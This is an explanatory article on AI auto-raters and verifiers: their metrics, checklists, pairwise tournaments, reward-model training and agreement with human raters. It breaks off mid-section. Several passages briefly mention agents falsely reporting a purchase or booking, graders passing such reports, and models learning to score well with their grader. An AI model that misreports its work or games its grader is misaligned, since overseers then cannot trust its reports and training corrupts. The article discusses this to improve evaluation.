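# Auto-raters for multimodal outputs and the design of evaluations for autonomous agents

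## What is an auto-rater, and what does it have to judge?

An auto-rater is an AI model that grades the work of other AI systems. It takes a prompt, an output and marking instructions, and returns a score, a verdict or a preference between two outputs. A large language model (LLM) in this role is called an "LLM judge", and one that also takes in images, video or audio is called a multimodal judge, or "MLLM-as-a-judge". People who test agents, which are AI systems that take many actions on their own to carry out a task, tend to say "verifier". Developers want auto-raters because AI systems produce far more than people can read or watch, and much of that output has no answer key.

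Suppose someone asks an image model for "three white and two brown eggs", a prompt that appears in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024). Checking the result is harder than it looks, because the checker has to count the eggs of each colour, not just detect eggs. Many different pictures would satisfy the prompt, including eggs in a bowl, eggs in a carton or a charcoal drawing of eggs. A stored "correct" picture would share almost no pixels with most of these, yet it might share nearly all of them with a picture in which one egg is the wrong colour.

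Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a pair of shoes on a shop's website for less than a certain price. The agent might search by keyword or browse by category, and it might need ten clicks or sixty. At the end, it writes a message saying it has bought the shoes. Code could compare that message with an expected string, but a match would show very little about whether the agent succeeded, because it can write the message without buying anything. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the same example with flights, where the agent may say it has booked one, but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database.

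### What came before

Older automatic metrics for text count the words an output shares with reference texts written by people. BLEU measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the references, and ROUGE measures how much of the references the output recovers. These metrics work tolerably when good answers resemble each other. When good answers differ, the metrics score a good image caption too low if its words aren't in the references, and a wrong one too high if its words are. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this weakness with captions for photographs. On one set of expert caption ratings, BLEU's rank correlation with the experts was only about 0.31, where 1 would mean the same order.

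Images had their own number, the Fréchet Inception Distance or FID, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. FID compares a pile of generated images with a pile of real ones. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each image into a list of features. The method then boils each pile down to the mean (m) and covariance (C) of those features and measures how far apart the two summaries are:

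FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C·C_w)^½)

Here w marks the real-world images, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and a lower score is better. The formula doesn't include the prompt, so FID can't show that the eggs are the wrong colour. It also describes a whole set of images at once, so it can't be used to analyse errors prompt by prompt, as *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) points out.

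FID can rank models differently than people do, even on realism. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers rated images from four models. They ranked Stable Diffusion first for realism and CogView2 third, even though CogView2 had the best FID of the four. *SDXL* (2023) similarly reports that SDXL, a later model in the Stable Diffusion line, had a worse FID than both of its predecessors, although people clearly preferred its images.

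CLIPScore at least takes the text into account. It relies on CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million image-caption pairs to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. With c for the caption's vector and v for the image's, the score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

and the 2.5 merely stretches the usual range of values to run from about 0 to 1. No reference text is necessary. On the expert ratings where BLEU managed 0.31, CLIPScore reached 0.51. But Hessel and colleagues designed it to grade captions of existing photographs, and researchers in image generation then borrowed it to grade pictures made from prompts, which are often more complicated than captions.

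CLIPScore is unreliable when a caption's meaning depends on word order. Lin and colleagues note that CLIP can treat a sentence as a "bag of words", so that a horse eating grass and grass eating a horse score much the same. Each puzzle in the Winoground test has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. CLIPScore matched all the captions and pictures correctly in 7.8% of the puzzles, compared with 16.7% for random guessing and 85.5% for people. Otani and colleagues found that images from two models got higher CLIPScores than real photographs with their own captions, though human raters thought the photographs matched best. The higher-scoring model, LAFITE, had been trained on an objective based on CLIP itself.

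The obvious alternative is to ask people. Otani and colleagues collected 15,000 ratings from 148 crowdworkers in 30 hours, which is manageable for a research paper but too slow for a team that changes its model every day. Human ratings can also be unreliable. When workers used a five-point scale with generic labels to rate whether an image matched its text, their agreement was 0.07, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. More specific labels raised it to 0.26, which is still low. Otani and colleagues also surveyed 37 earlier papers on image generation and found that 20 used human raters, but none of those reported how much the raters agreed.

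### The turn to model graders

The LLM judge dates, as a subject of systematic study, to June 2023. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, considered BLEU and ROUGE useless for open-ended chat and human rating too slow and costly, so they asked GPT-4, at that time OpenAI's strongest model, to compare the answers of rival chatbots. They checked its choices against about 3,000 votes by experts and another 3,000 from the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, which is roughly how often people agreed with each other. (Raw agreement is a crude measure, since two raters will sometimes agree by luck.)

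The multimodal version followed in February 2024 with *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which assembled 4,414 pairs of images and instructions covering tasks such as captioning, charts and mathematics. Several models answered, and eleven models graded the answers. The best judge was GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could take in images. Leaving ties aside, it picked the same winner as the human annotators 77% of the time. Its scores on a scale from 1 to 5 matched human judgment less well, with a correlation of 0.49. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) counts this as the first attempt to measure how well vision-language models judge, and names later benchmarks that cover video and audio.

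The judges that Chen and colleagues tested graded text *about* images, not the quality of generated images. In *GenAI Arena*, Jiang, Ku and colleagues sketch the separate history of using models for that second task. T2I-CompBench used a small multimodal model to grade generated images, TIFA used a visual question-answering model to answer questions about each image, and VIEScore used multimodal models to rate both generated and edited images. Jiang and colleagues call the judges of images and video "auto-raters".

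### The forms a judgment can take

In pointwise scoring, the auto-rater rates each output by itself on a scale. This takes only one call per output and lets a developer compare this month's scores with last month's. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores can miss small differences between outputs and are likely to shift if the judge model changes.

In pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two outputs to the same prompt, usually with a tie allowed. Choosing is easier than scoring for both auto-raters and people. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of competitors, so ten image models make 45 pairs for each prompt and fifty make 1,225. A win is also only relative, since one of two pictures can win even if both show the wrong number of eggs.

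Reference-guided scoring gives the judge a reference answer to grade against. This helps a great deal when a correct answer exists. In a small test on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference solution and in 3 of 20 with one. It would help less with the eggs, since any reference picture is only one of many good answers.

An auto-rater can work in any of these ways with or without a rubric, a list of criteria that often carry points. A rubric for the egg picture might require exactly five eggs, three white and two brown, with realistic shells. I think the argument for rubrics most likely to convince a sceptic comes from how people disagree. In *FRABench and GenEval*, Hong, Ying and colleagues (2025) observed that human raters mostly agree on what each quality means but differ on how much weight it deserves. For example, one reader of a story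 might care most about creativity, and another about whether the plot makes sense. Naming the qualities in advance removes some of that variation, but someone still has to decide how many points each is worth.

### Grading an agent

With an agent, the thing to grade is a trajectory, the full record of what it observed, what it did and what it finally answered. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, write it as

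τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T)

where each s is a screenshot and each a is an action such as a click or a keystroke. T may be a handful for filling in a form and run into the hundreds for longer jobs. Around the model sits a harness, the software that gives it tools, manages its context and runs the test. Anthropic separates the part that lets the model act from the part that runs and grades the tests, and stresses that a test of "an agent" is always a test of a model and its harness together.

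Code can sometimes grade an agent through a state check, which inspects the files, database or application that the agent leaves behind. The standard early example is *WebArena* (2023), a set of 812 tasks on self-hosted websites, including a shop. *Beyond Browsing* (2024) explains that if the task is to put certain items in the cart, the check is whether those items are now in the cart. For questions and navigation tasks, the checks are on the answer or the web address. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) states that success depends on the final state or the answer, and that the agent need not follow any particular trajectory. A state check is about as close as agent testing comes to an answer key, but it requires access to the shop's data. Testers who host the shop have that access, but those who send the agent to a real retailer generally have only the record of the run, which a person or a model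 then has to judge.

Suppose the agent finds the right shoes and the site demands a login that nobody gave it. Did it fail? The user has no shoes, yet the agent made no mistake. Rosset and colleagues answer with two grades. Their outcome score is a yes or no to the question "would a reasonable user consider the task done?", and here it is a no. Their process score measures how well the agent acted given what it could control, and here it is full marks. They compute the process score from a rubric:

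process score = points earned ÷ points available, counting only the criteria that apply

The restriction matters for conditional instructions. If a user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic, only one of those two criteria should count in any given run.

The process and outcome grades can also differ when there is a side effect, something the agent changed that the user did not ask for. An agent that buys the right product but adds a warranty fails on outcome and loses only part of its process score, depending on how serious the extra is. Rosset and colleagues assume that users would object to the warranty but not to an agent rounding $5.95 to $6. That seems sensible, but another team could make different assumptions about what users would mind.

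A computer-use agent works through a screen, so its trajectory is largely a series of pictures, and whoever grades it has to judge images repeatedly. *VeriCUA* (2026), a study of a verifier for such agents, gives examples of how this goes wrong. In one shopping run, the last screenshot shows cheap shoes, but the text describing the page's elements lists prices above the limit. In another run, every judge passed a desktop task because the exported file looked finished, but a preview frame shows the text at the top of the picture instead of in the centre. A third agent recommended a park in a well-written answer, and two of three judges passed it, although a map from 18 steps before the end shows a closer park. An auto-rater for agents therefore needs the same skills as one for images, and it must also be able to find the one frame that matters.

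### What depends on the grades

Leaderboards are the most visible use. Many of them turn pairwise verdicts into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one competitor beats the other:

P(i beats j) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

A model rated 1200 should beat one rated 1100 about 64% of the time. Jiang and colleagues computed such ratings for image and video models from public votes. *GenArena* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the voters with a multimodal model to judge image editing on 6,086 prompts. Any consistent bias in that model's judgments can therefore shift ratings across the whole ranking.

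Companies also use grades to decide what to release. Anthropic says that a team with good tests can move to a new model in days, while a team without them needs weeks of manual checking. It gives the example of Descript, whose agent edits video for users. Descript's language-model graders apply the product team's criteria, and people check the graders from time to time. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) is aimed at uses such as advertising and customer service, where firms need to check the quality and safety of more generated images than human reviewers can handle.

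Auto-raters have the most far-reaching effects when they are used for training. A reward model is an auto-rater trained on preference data, and developers often use its scores to train other models. They can use an agent verifier's verdicts in the same way. If the grader passes an agent that falsely reported making a purchase, training makes such false reports more likely, which is why Rosset and colleagues worry that bad verification corrupts training data as well as benchmarks. LAFITE, whose images got a higher CLIPScore than real photographs, was an early and fairly harmless case of a model learning to score well with its grader.

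## How is an auto-rater for images, video and audio built?

The simplest way to build a multimodal auto-rater is to give good instructions to a general model that accepts images, such as one of Google's or OpenAI's, with no extra training. The developer sends the model the original prompt, the generated image and a rubric, and code extracts the scores from the reply.

*AtelierEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well people and language models write prompts for image generators, uses a fairly typical template for its judge. The judge gets the task, the image, a scale from 1 to 5 with written definitions, and some worked examples. It must analyse the task, look at the image, and then give each named dimension a whole-number score and a short reason. The reply has to be in JSON so that code can extract the scores.

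Scoring named dimensions separately helps because a single overall score is ambiguous. If the prompt asks for three white and two brown eggs, a realistic picture of six eggs might get 5 out of 5 for realism and 2 for following the prompt. A developer can use those two scores to decide what to fix, but their average could also describe a mediocre picture of the right eggs.

The rubric can be the same for every prompt or different for each. Google Cloud's *Details for managed rubric-based metrics* calls these static and adaptive rubrics in its description of a commercial evaluation service. With an adaptive rubric, a model first writes criteria for the prompt and then checks the output against them. Google Cloud also has a rubric-based auto-rater for text-to-image and text-to-video. Image generation researchers were already writing criteria for each prompt in 2023, in the form of questions.

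### Splitting the prompt into questions

The method began with Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, who borrowed it from people who check summaries by asking questions about them. It has five steps:

1. A language model (GPT-3 at the time) lists the elements of the prompt, such as its objects, actions and adjectives.
2. The same model writes two questions for each element. One should get a "yes" if the picture is faithful, and the other has the element itself as its answer.
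3. A second language model tries to answer the questions from the prompt alone. If it disagrees with GPT-3 about a question, that question is out.
4. A vision model answers the remaining questions from the picture.
5. The score is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions.

For the prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", GPT-3 found six elements and wrote twelve questions, including "Is the dog wet?" and "Is the dog wet or dry?" If all twelve passed the third step, a picture whose only error was a dry dog would score 10/12, or 0.83. GPT-3 also wrote "What type of place is this?" twice, with "beach" as the correct answer once and "ocean" the other time. The third step is meant to catch this kind of fault. TIFA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. TIFA also lists the questions that a picture failed.

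*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) set out to fix problems with these questions. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" combines two checks, so a "no" could mean that the motorcycle is missing or that it's red. "Is there a motorcycle?" and "What type of vehicle is this?" both check for the motorcycle, so that part of the prompt counts twice. Vision models would also answer that there was no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle was blue.

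Cho and colleagues had a language model break the prompt into the smallest statements that can be true or false, turn each into a yes/no question, and record which questions depend on which. For example, a question about a motorcycle's colour depends on whether there is a motorcycle, so the method skips the colour question if the answer to the first is "no". Experts checked the questions for 30 prompts and found that 97.5% were unique, compared with 65.4% of TIFA's.

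Language models can still miss parts of a long prompt or ask about things that aren't in it. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, made three changes to TIFA. They had the language model mark every word that a picture could show and write a question for each one, gave partial credit when the vision model was unsure of its answer, and used another model to remove questions that the prompt didn't support. Adding these changes in turn raised the correlation with human ratings on one set of prompts from 0.32 to 0.34, then 0.42, then 0.51. Much of TIFA's error therefore seems to have come from the questions rather than from the vision model's reading of the image.

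Lin and colleagues went the other way and asked only one question. Their VQAScore puts the whole prompt into a template, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no", and the score is the probability that the vision model gives to "Yes":

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question)

They objected that splitting a prompt can destroy its meaning. From "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", Cho and colleagues' method produced "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?" A picture with the two moods swapped could pass both questions. To use VQAScore, a developer needs access to the model's probabilities, which not every commercial model provides.

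Wiles and colleagues found hardly any difference between a checklist and the single question used by VQAScore. With the same Gemini model behind both methods, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.59 for their checklist and 0.57 for VQAScore on one set of prompts, and 0.58 and 0.54 on the other. When the task was to pick the better of two images, each method did better on one set. The underlying model may matter more than the method. TIFA's correlation on a single test set ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 depending on which models wrote and answered the questions. The better reason to use a checklist is that it identifies what went wrong.

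Checklists are still in use, with newer models and more questions. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) used one call to a Gemini 3 model to turn each prompt into yes/no questions, some of which depend on others. Prompts averaged about 18 questions, compared with about six in TIFA, and had as many as 70. The share of "yes" answers then served as a reward for training an image model. If a question fails, those that depend on it count as "no" without the judge having to answer them. For example, if one of 18 questions asks whether there is a dog and five others depend on it, leaving out the dog lowers the reward by a third when all the other answers are "yes". *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) also lets its judge answer "irrelevant", but by default that answer gets no credit.

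*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) uses a shorter list of at most eight statements per prompt, written by GPT-6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash. A vision model checks whether each statement is true of the image. The instructions keep an attribute with its object, so "a blue motorcycle" is one requirement, where Cho and colleagues would have made two. They also forbid requirements about quality or style that aren't in the prompt.

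Another current version is Soft-TIFA, the score for the GenEval 2 benchmark. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports it with two judges answering identical questions, a sensible precaution against an image model that has only learned to score well with one of them. It also averages the answers in two ways, with an ordinary mean and a geometric mean. Answers worth 1, 1, 1 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.78 but a geometric mean of 0.56, so getting one thing badly wrong lowers a picture's geometric mean much more.

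These scores can also improve the output directly. In *GenAI-Bench* (2024), selecting the image with the highest VQAScore from nine candidates per prompt raised human ratings of how well the images matched their prompts. This method worked even for DALL-E 3, whose weights were not public.

### Running a tournament

A judge that scores images one at a time has to apply the same standard for a "4" across thousands of calls. Li and colleagues tested this consistency by running Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open model, five times on the same inputs and measuring agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On prompts from one image-editing benchmark, alpha was 0.52 when the model scored images separately and 0.66 when it compared them in pairs.

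The GenArena benchmark therefore uses only comparisons. The judge receives an editing instruction and two edited images, and must pick one. It then compares the same images in the opposite order. An image wins if the judge picks it both times. Otherwise, code records a tie, which counts as half a win for each image. A judge that always picked the first image would produce only ties.

Banning the judge from declaring ties greatly improved its accuracy on pairs in which people saw a clear winner. When Li and colleagues allowed ties, the judge chose "tie" for nearly 40% of these pairs, and its accuracy was 54.9%. With a forced choice it was 83.9%. Some of this gain was inevitable, because "tie" is always wrong for these pairs, and random guessing would get half of the ones it had called ties right. But if the judge's other answers stayed the same, it must have picked the right winner in about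 three quarters of the pairs it had called ties.

To turn wins into a ranking, GenArena uses the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Elo formula in different units. Each competitor has a strength s, and the log of the odds that i beats j is the difference between their strengths:

ln(P(i beats j) ÷ P(j beats i)) = s_i − s_j

Because differences add up, the model can predict the results of matches that never took place. Suppose image model A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so the log-odds are ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, which add up to ln 4.5 ≈ 1.50. A should therefore beat C with odds of 4.5 to 1, or about 82% of the time. On the Elo scale, A is rated about 191 points above B, and B about 70 points above C.

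Real results never fit this perfectly, so GenArena chooses the ratings that make the recorded results most probable. It maximises

Σ W_ij × ln P(i beats j)

where W_ij is the number of times that i beat j. The model assumes that all competitors sit on a single line from weak to strong. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, no set of ratings can reproduce that. It can also matter which prompts go into the ranking. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 came second in GenArena at basic edits but seventh at combining several reference images.

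Li and colleagues measured how often judges preferred the same output as people did, both when scoring outputs separately and when comparing them in pairs. For Qwen3-VL 8B, switching to pairs raised accuracy from 58.3% to 83.7% on one set of image edits, from 49.1% to 60.5% on image generation, and from 57.0% to 61.5% on one set of videos. Their headline gain of more than 20 points therefore comes from image editing. One judge that had already been trained to score images got slightly worse on the same edits, falling from 75.0% to 73.3%. Another small open model reached 87.2% with pairs, well above GPT-5's 75.5%, but GPT-5 had to score the images separately, so this doesn't show that the small model is the better judge.

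GenArena's method had a rank correlation of 0.86 with LMArena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes, while separate scores had a correlation of only 0.36. These figures cover just seven models, and the two methods used different judges. GPT-4.1 gave the separate scores, most of which came from earlier papers, while Qwen3-VL 8B made the comparisons. On GenArena's full set of prompts, the correlation was 0.87 for basic edits, 0.80 for edits that need reasoning and 0.50 for combining images. Li and colleagues attribute the 0.50 to LMArena's simpler prompts, which is plausible but hard to check from the rankings alone.

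The judge that produced that full leaderboard, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, agreed with people on only 68% of individual pairs in a separate test. A judge can be wrong about a third of the time and still produce a decent ranking, because random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, although consistent biases do not.

*K-Sort Eval* reduces the work needed to run a tournament. Its judge ranks several outputs at once (ranking five compares ten pairs), and the method corrects the judge using cases where thousands of human votes are available. It also chooses the most informative opponents for each new model. It typically needs fewer than 90 runs of the new model to match a ranking based on human votes.

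### Training a judge on preferences

A developer with enough human choices can train the judge itself. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, describe the usual recipe for a reward model, in their case one that grades written answers about images. They take a pretrained multimodal model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a small network, the reward head, that outputs a single number r. Each training example has a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected one, and training minimises

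loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

This loss uses the Bradley-Terry model again, so the σ term is the probability that the chosen output wins if r measures an output's strength. When the two rewards are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen output is ahead by 2, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it is behind by 2, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore changes the model most on pairs it ranks wrongly and very little on pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin.

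The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 100 to every reward would not change it, so a reward of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with another reward. Some developers add a penalty that keeps rewards near zero. The loss also doesn't capture why people chose an answer. If they tended to pick longer answers, the model can learn to reward length. One common correction divides the reward by the logarithm of the answer's length.

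A judge that outputs only a number is fast but doesn't explain its score. Another kind of judge writes out its reasoning and then names a winner. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds on the same data, and neither did better on every benchmark. The reasoning judge won on one, 76.8% to 70.0%, largely because of questions about coding and safety, while the scorer won on another, 75.6% to 71.4%. They chose the scorer for their own model because it takes less compute to run during training.

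*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a middle way called VL-MDR. The model picks the three qualities most relevant to the request from a list of 21 named qualities, such as object counting or privacy. It then scores the answer on each and combines the scores into a weighted total, all in a single pass. Its accuracy on one benchmark was 73.1%, compared with 73.0% for the best comparable scorer without named qualities, so scoring the qualities separately doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy.

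When a judge scores named qualities, the developer still decides what matters. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lets the user decide by making the criterion part of the input. The judge receives a criterion in ordinary language, a prompt and two outputs. One user might want the more realistic of two pictures and another the more playful one, so the same pair can have different winners.

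Jin and colleagues' benchmark has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students wrote the judging criteria and labelled the pairs. For training, Jin and colleagues combined 248,000 ordinary preference pairs with 69,000 pairs that each came with a criterion written by GPT-4o. Leaving out the pairs with criteria cut accuracy from 65.4% to 58.7% when ties were allowed.

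Audio was the weakest area for existing judges. On pairs of generated sounds, with ties excluded, GPT-4o's audio version was right 53.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. Jin and colleagues' trained scorer reached 66.4%, even though its preference data covered only text, images and video. This suggests that some judging ability carries over between media, although all of the test sounds came from a single generator. With ties included, the gap is wider, at 64.0% for the trained scorer and 44.5% for GPT-4o. But Jin and colleagues set the tie threshold for scorers like theirs to whatever gave the best result on the test itself, so the smaller gap is safer to quote.

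### Reinforcement learning for judges

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a judge to reproduce labelled answers, can teach it the format of the test along with the skill. Wu and colleagues showed this by comparing it with reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes its own reasoning and verdict and gets a reward for the result:

reward = (1 − α) × accuracy + α × format

Accuracy is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. Format is 1 if the reply has the required structure, with reasoning first. The weight α sets the balance between the two. The judge answers each question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above their average. Wu and colleagues trained one model this way on six datasets covering safety, visual quality and how well images match text.

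The two methods scored similarly on new examples of the same tasks. Wu and colleagues then asked both judges, which had been trained on single images, to choose between two. On safety, the supervised judge scored 49.4 out of 100 on macro-F1, which gives both possible verdicts equal weight. This was far below the 73.1 of the same model with no training, while the judge trained with reinforcement learning scored 82.2. On matching images to text, however, the reinforcement learning judge beat the untrained model by only about one point, so the evidence for reinforcement learning comes mainly from the safety result.

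*VA-Judger* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) combines most of the ideas so far in a judge for video with sound. It was built because developers were grading such clips with separate metrics for picture, sound and synchronisation. A clip can have excellent synchronisation but show the wrong event, or have beautiful pictures but music in the wrong mood. VA-Judger receives the prompt and two complete clips. It scores each clip from 1 to 10 on prompt alignment, consistency between video and audio, audio quality, video quality, and completeness and coherence, and then picks a winner.

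Training went from easy to hard:

1. The judge learned the format from 4,390 pairs with an obvious gap in quality. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the model answers, as it had agreed with people on 80% of such pairs in a trial.
2. The harder pairs were two attempts by the same generator at the same prompt. Gemini agreed with people on only 60% of these, so annotators labelled 9,146 of them and named the qualities that had decided their choice. Huang and colleagues kept Gemini's written answer only if it picked the same winner and gave that clip the higher score on every quality that the annotator had named. That left 4,436.
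3. Reinforcement learning gave half of the reward for picking the right clip and half for the share of those named qualities on which the judge's scores pointed the right way. A judge that picks the right clip but gets only one of two qualities right earns 0.75.

On 1,150 test pairs, VA-Judger matched human judgments 68.4% of the time. Seven separate metrics scored between 50% and 57%, and combining them reached only 58.7%. On clips from generators not seen in training, VA-Judger's agreement fell to 63.4%, which is useful but far from reliable on any one pair.

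Huang and colleagues then used VA-Judger's scores to train a video generator, LTX-2. Viewers preferred the result in 62% of 4,000 three-way choices, compared with 28% for a version trained on separate metrics and 10% for the original. But one automatic measure of how far sound and picture are out of sync got worse, from 0.43 to 0.59, while the version trained on that measure improved to 0.23. The viewers' choices suggest that this mattered less than the other improvements, but it could also be a real flaw that VA-Judger detects poorly.

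### What the judge never receives

Even a better judge can't assess what is missing from its input. A judge that takes only images can't assess a video's soundtrack. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a prompt, so the rest doesn't affect its score. Jin and colleagues show their judges a 3D object as a set of rendered views, so the judges can't detect a hole that is visible only from another angle.

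Long videos are the most common case. A minute of video at 30 frames per second has 1,800 frames, and a judge that receives one frame per second gets 60. Something that lasts half a second, such as a hand passing through a table, has about a 50% chance of falling between two samples. If it does, the judge receives the same input as it would for a flawless video and can't tell the two apart, however well it reasons. The only remedy is to sample more frames, or to sample again around the suspicious moment, and both require more compute.

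The way a method combines frames can lose information too. Lin and colleagues extended VQAScore to video by scoring sampled frames separately and averaging the scores. An average doesn't depend on order, so a video of a glass falling and shattering gets the same score as those frames in reverse. A judge that takes in all the frames together has the information to tell the two apart. Wiles and colleagues adapted their checklist to video using a Gemini model that accepts long inputs. The checklist picked the video people preferred 55.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for VQAScore with the same model.

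### Comparing the designs

Suppose a developer compares ten image models on 1,000 prompts, for a total of 10,000 images. The table is based on a checklist with 18 questions per prompt and a tournament that compares every pair of models on every prompt, in both orders.

| Design | Model calls | Preference data needed to build it | What it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge with a rubric | 10,000 | None | Scores and reasons on any quality that the developer can describe |
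| Question checklist | 1,000 to write the questions, then up to 180,000 answers | None | Which parts of the prompt the image missed |
| Pairwise tournament | 90,000 | None | A ranking, with no absolute standard |
| Trained scorer | 10,000 fast ones | Often tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs | One number, usually without reasons |
| Trained reasoning judge | 10,000 slow ones, or 90,000 if it compares pairs | Thousands of labelled examples or more | A verdict with reasons |

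Batching the questions means the checklist takes less compute than it seems to, and a tournament can skip many of its matches. For a one-off comparison of ten models, 90,000 calls to a small open model may well be practical. But training an image generator requires a reward for every image it produces along the way, so a fast scorer has an obvious advantage there.

The checklist's questions cover only what the prompt mentions, so an ugly picture with all the right objects can get full marks. A scorer trained on people's choices may instead give a high reward to an attractive picture with one egg too many. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* trains on both kinds of reward together.

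## How do you check an auto-rater against human raters?

To check an auto-rater, a developer has people grade some of the same outputs and compares the two sets of grades. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the outputs that the auto-rater will grade in practice. A sample of only clear successes and clear failures would make the auto-rater look better than it is.
2. Have several people label each output without seeing each other's labels or the auto-rater's verdict. Even if they later get to read the auto-rater's reasons and revise their labels, the first round has to be blind, or some of the agreement will just be people going along with the machine.
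3. Measure how far the people agree with each other.
4. Combine their labels, often by majority vote, and measure the auto-rater against the result.

The result of the fourth step is hard to interpret without the third. If two people agree on 75% of outputs, an auto-rater that agrees with them on 74% is doing about as well as another person would, but if they agree on 99%, the same auto-rater is poor.

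Suppose people mark 30 of an agent's 100 runs as successes. The auto-rater passes 27 of those 30, but also 14 of the 70 failures.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, or accuracy if the human labels count as correct. The auto-rater agrees with the human raters on 27 successes and 56 failures out of 100 runs, so its accuracy is 83%. That is only 13 points higher than the 70% an auto-rater would get by marking every run as a failure without looking at it.

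Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance. People pass 30% of the runs and the auto-rater passes 41%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both pass 0.30 × 0.41 = 12.3% of runs and both fail 0.70 × 0.59 = 41.3%, for a total of 53.6%. Kappa is the share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement that the auto-rater covers:

κ = (0.83 − 0.536) ÷ (1 − 0.536) ≈ 0.63

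Scott's pi uses the same formula but calculates chance agreement as if both raters had the same pass rate, here their average of 35.5%. It also comes to 0.63 here, but it falls below kappa when one rater passes far more runs than the other. Krippendorff's alpha extends this approach to more than two raters, rating scales and missing labels.

None of these measures shows which kind of mistake the auto-rater makes. It fails 3 of the 30 successes, a false negative rate of 10%, and passes 14 of the 70 failures, a false positive rate of 20%. Balanced accuracy averages its accuracy on successes (90%) and on failures (80%), which gives 0.85. The auto-rater that fails everything would get 0.50. Youden's J contains the same information, but on a scale where a useless rater gets 0. Here it is 0.90 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.70. Precision, the share of the auto-rater's passes that are actual successes, is 27/41,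 or 66%.

Spearman's rank correlation is for scores and rankings instead of yes-or-no verdicts. With n items, no ties, and d for the difference between an item's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Suppose the 100 runs came from five agents, and the auto-rater ranks the agents as people do except that it swaps second and third place. Then ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90. An auto-rater that scores everything two points too low can still have a perfect correlation. That is fine for a leaderboard, but a rule that releases any model scoring above 7 could then block a model that people would score at 8.

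Suppose the same auto-rater, with the same error rates, grades a weaker agent that truly succeeds 5% of the time. In 1,000 runs there are 50 successes and 950 failures. The auto-rater passes 45 of the successes and 190 of the failures, so only about a fifth of the runs it passes are successes, and the agent appears to succeed 23.5% of the time.

| Measure | What it tells a developer | Agent that succeeds 30% of the time | Agent that succeeds 5% of the time |
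|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | How often the verdicts match | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Cohen's kappa | How far agreement exceeds chance, given each rater's own pass rate | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Scott's pi | How far agreement exceeds chance, given a shared pass rate | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| False positive rate | How often a failure passes | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| False negative rate | How often a success fails | 0.10 | 0.10 |
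| Balanced accuracy | How well the auto-rater does on successes and failures, weighted equally | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Precision | How far to trust a pass | 0.66 | 0.19 |

Kappa drops from 0.63 to 0.25 for the weaker agent, even though the auto-rater hasn't changed. A kappa measured on one agent is therefore a poor guide to the auto-rater's agreement with humans on another agent with a different success rate. Precision matters most when the auto-rater's passes are used as training rewards, because four out of five rewards for the weaker agent would go to failures.

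### Correcting the success rate

The auto-rater's pass rate mixes real successes with false passes:

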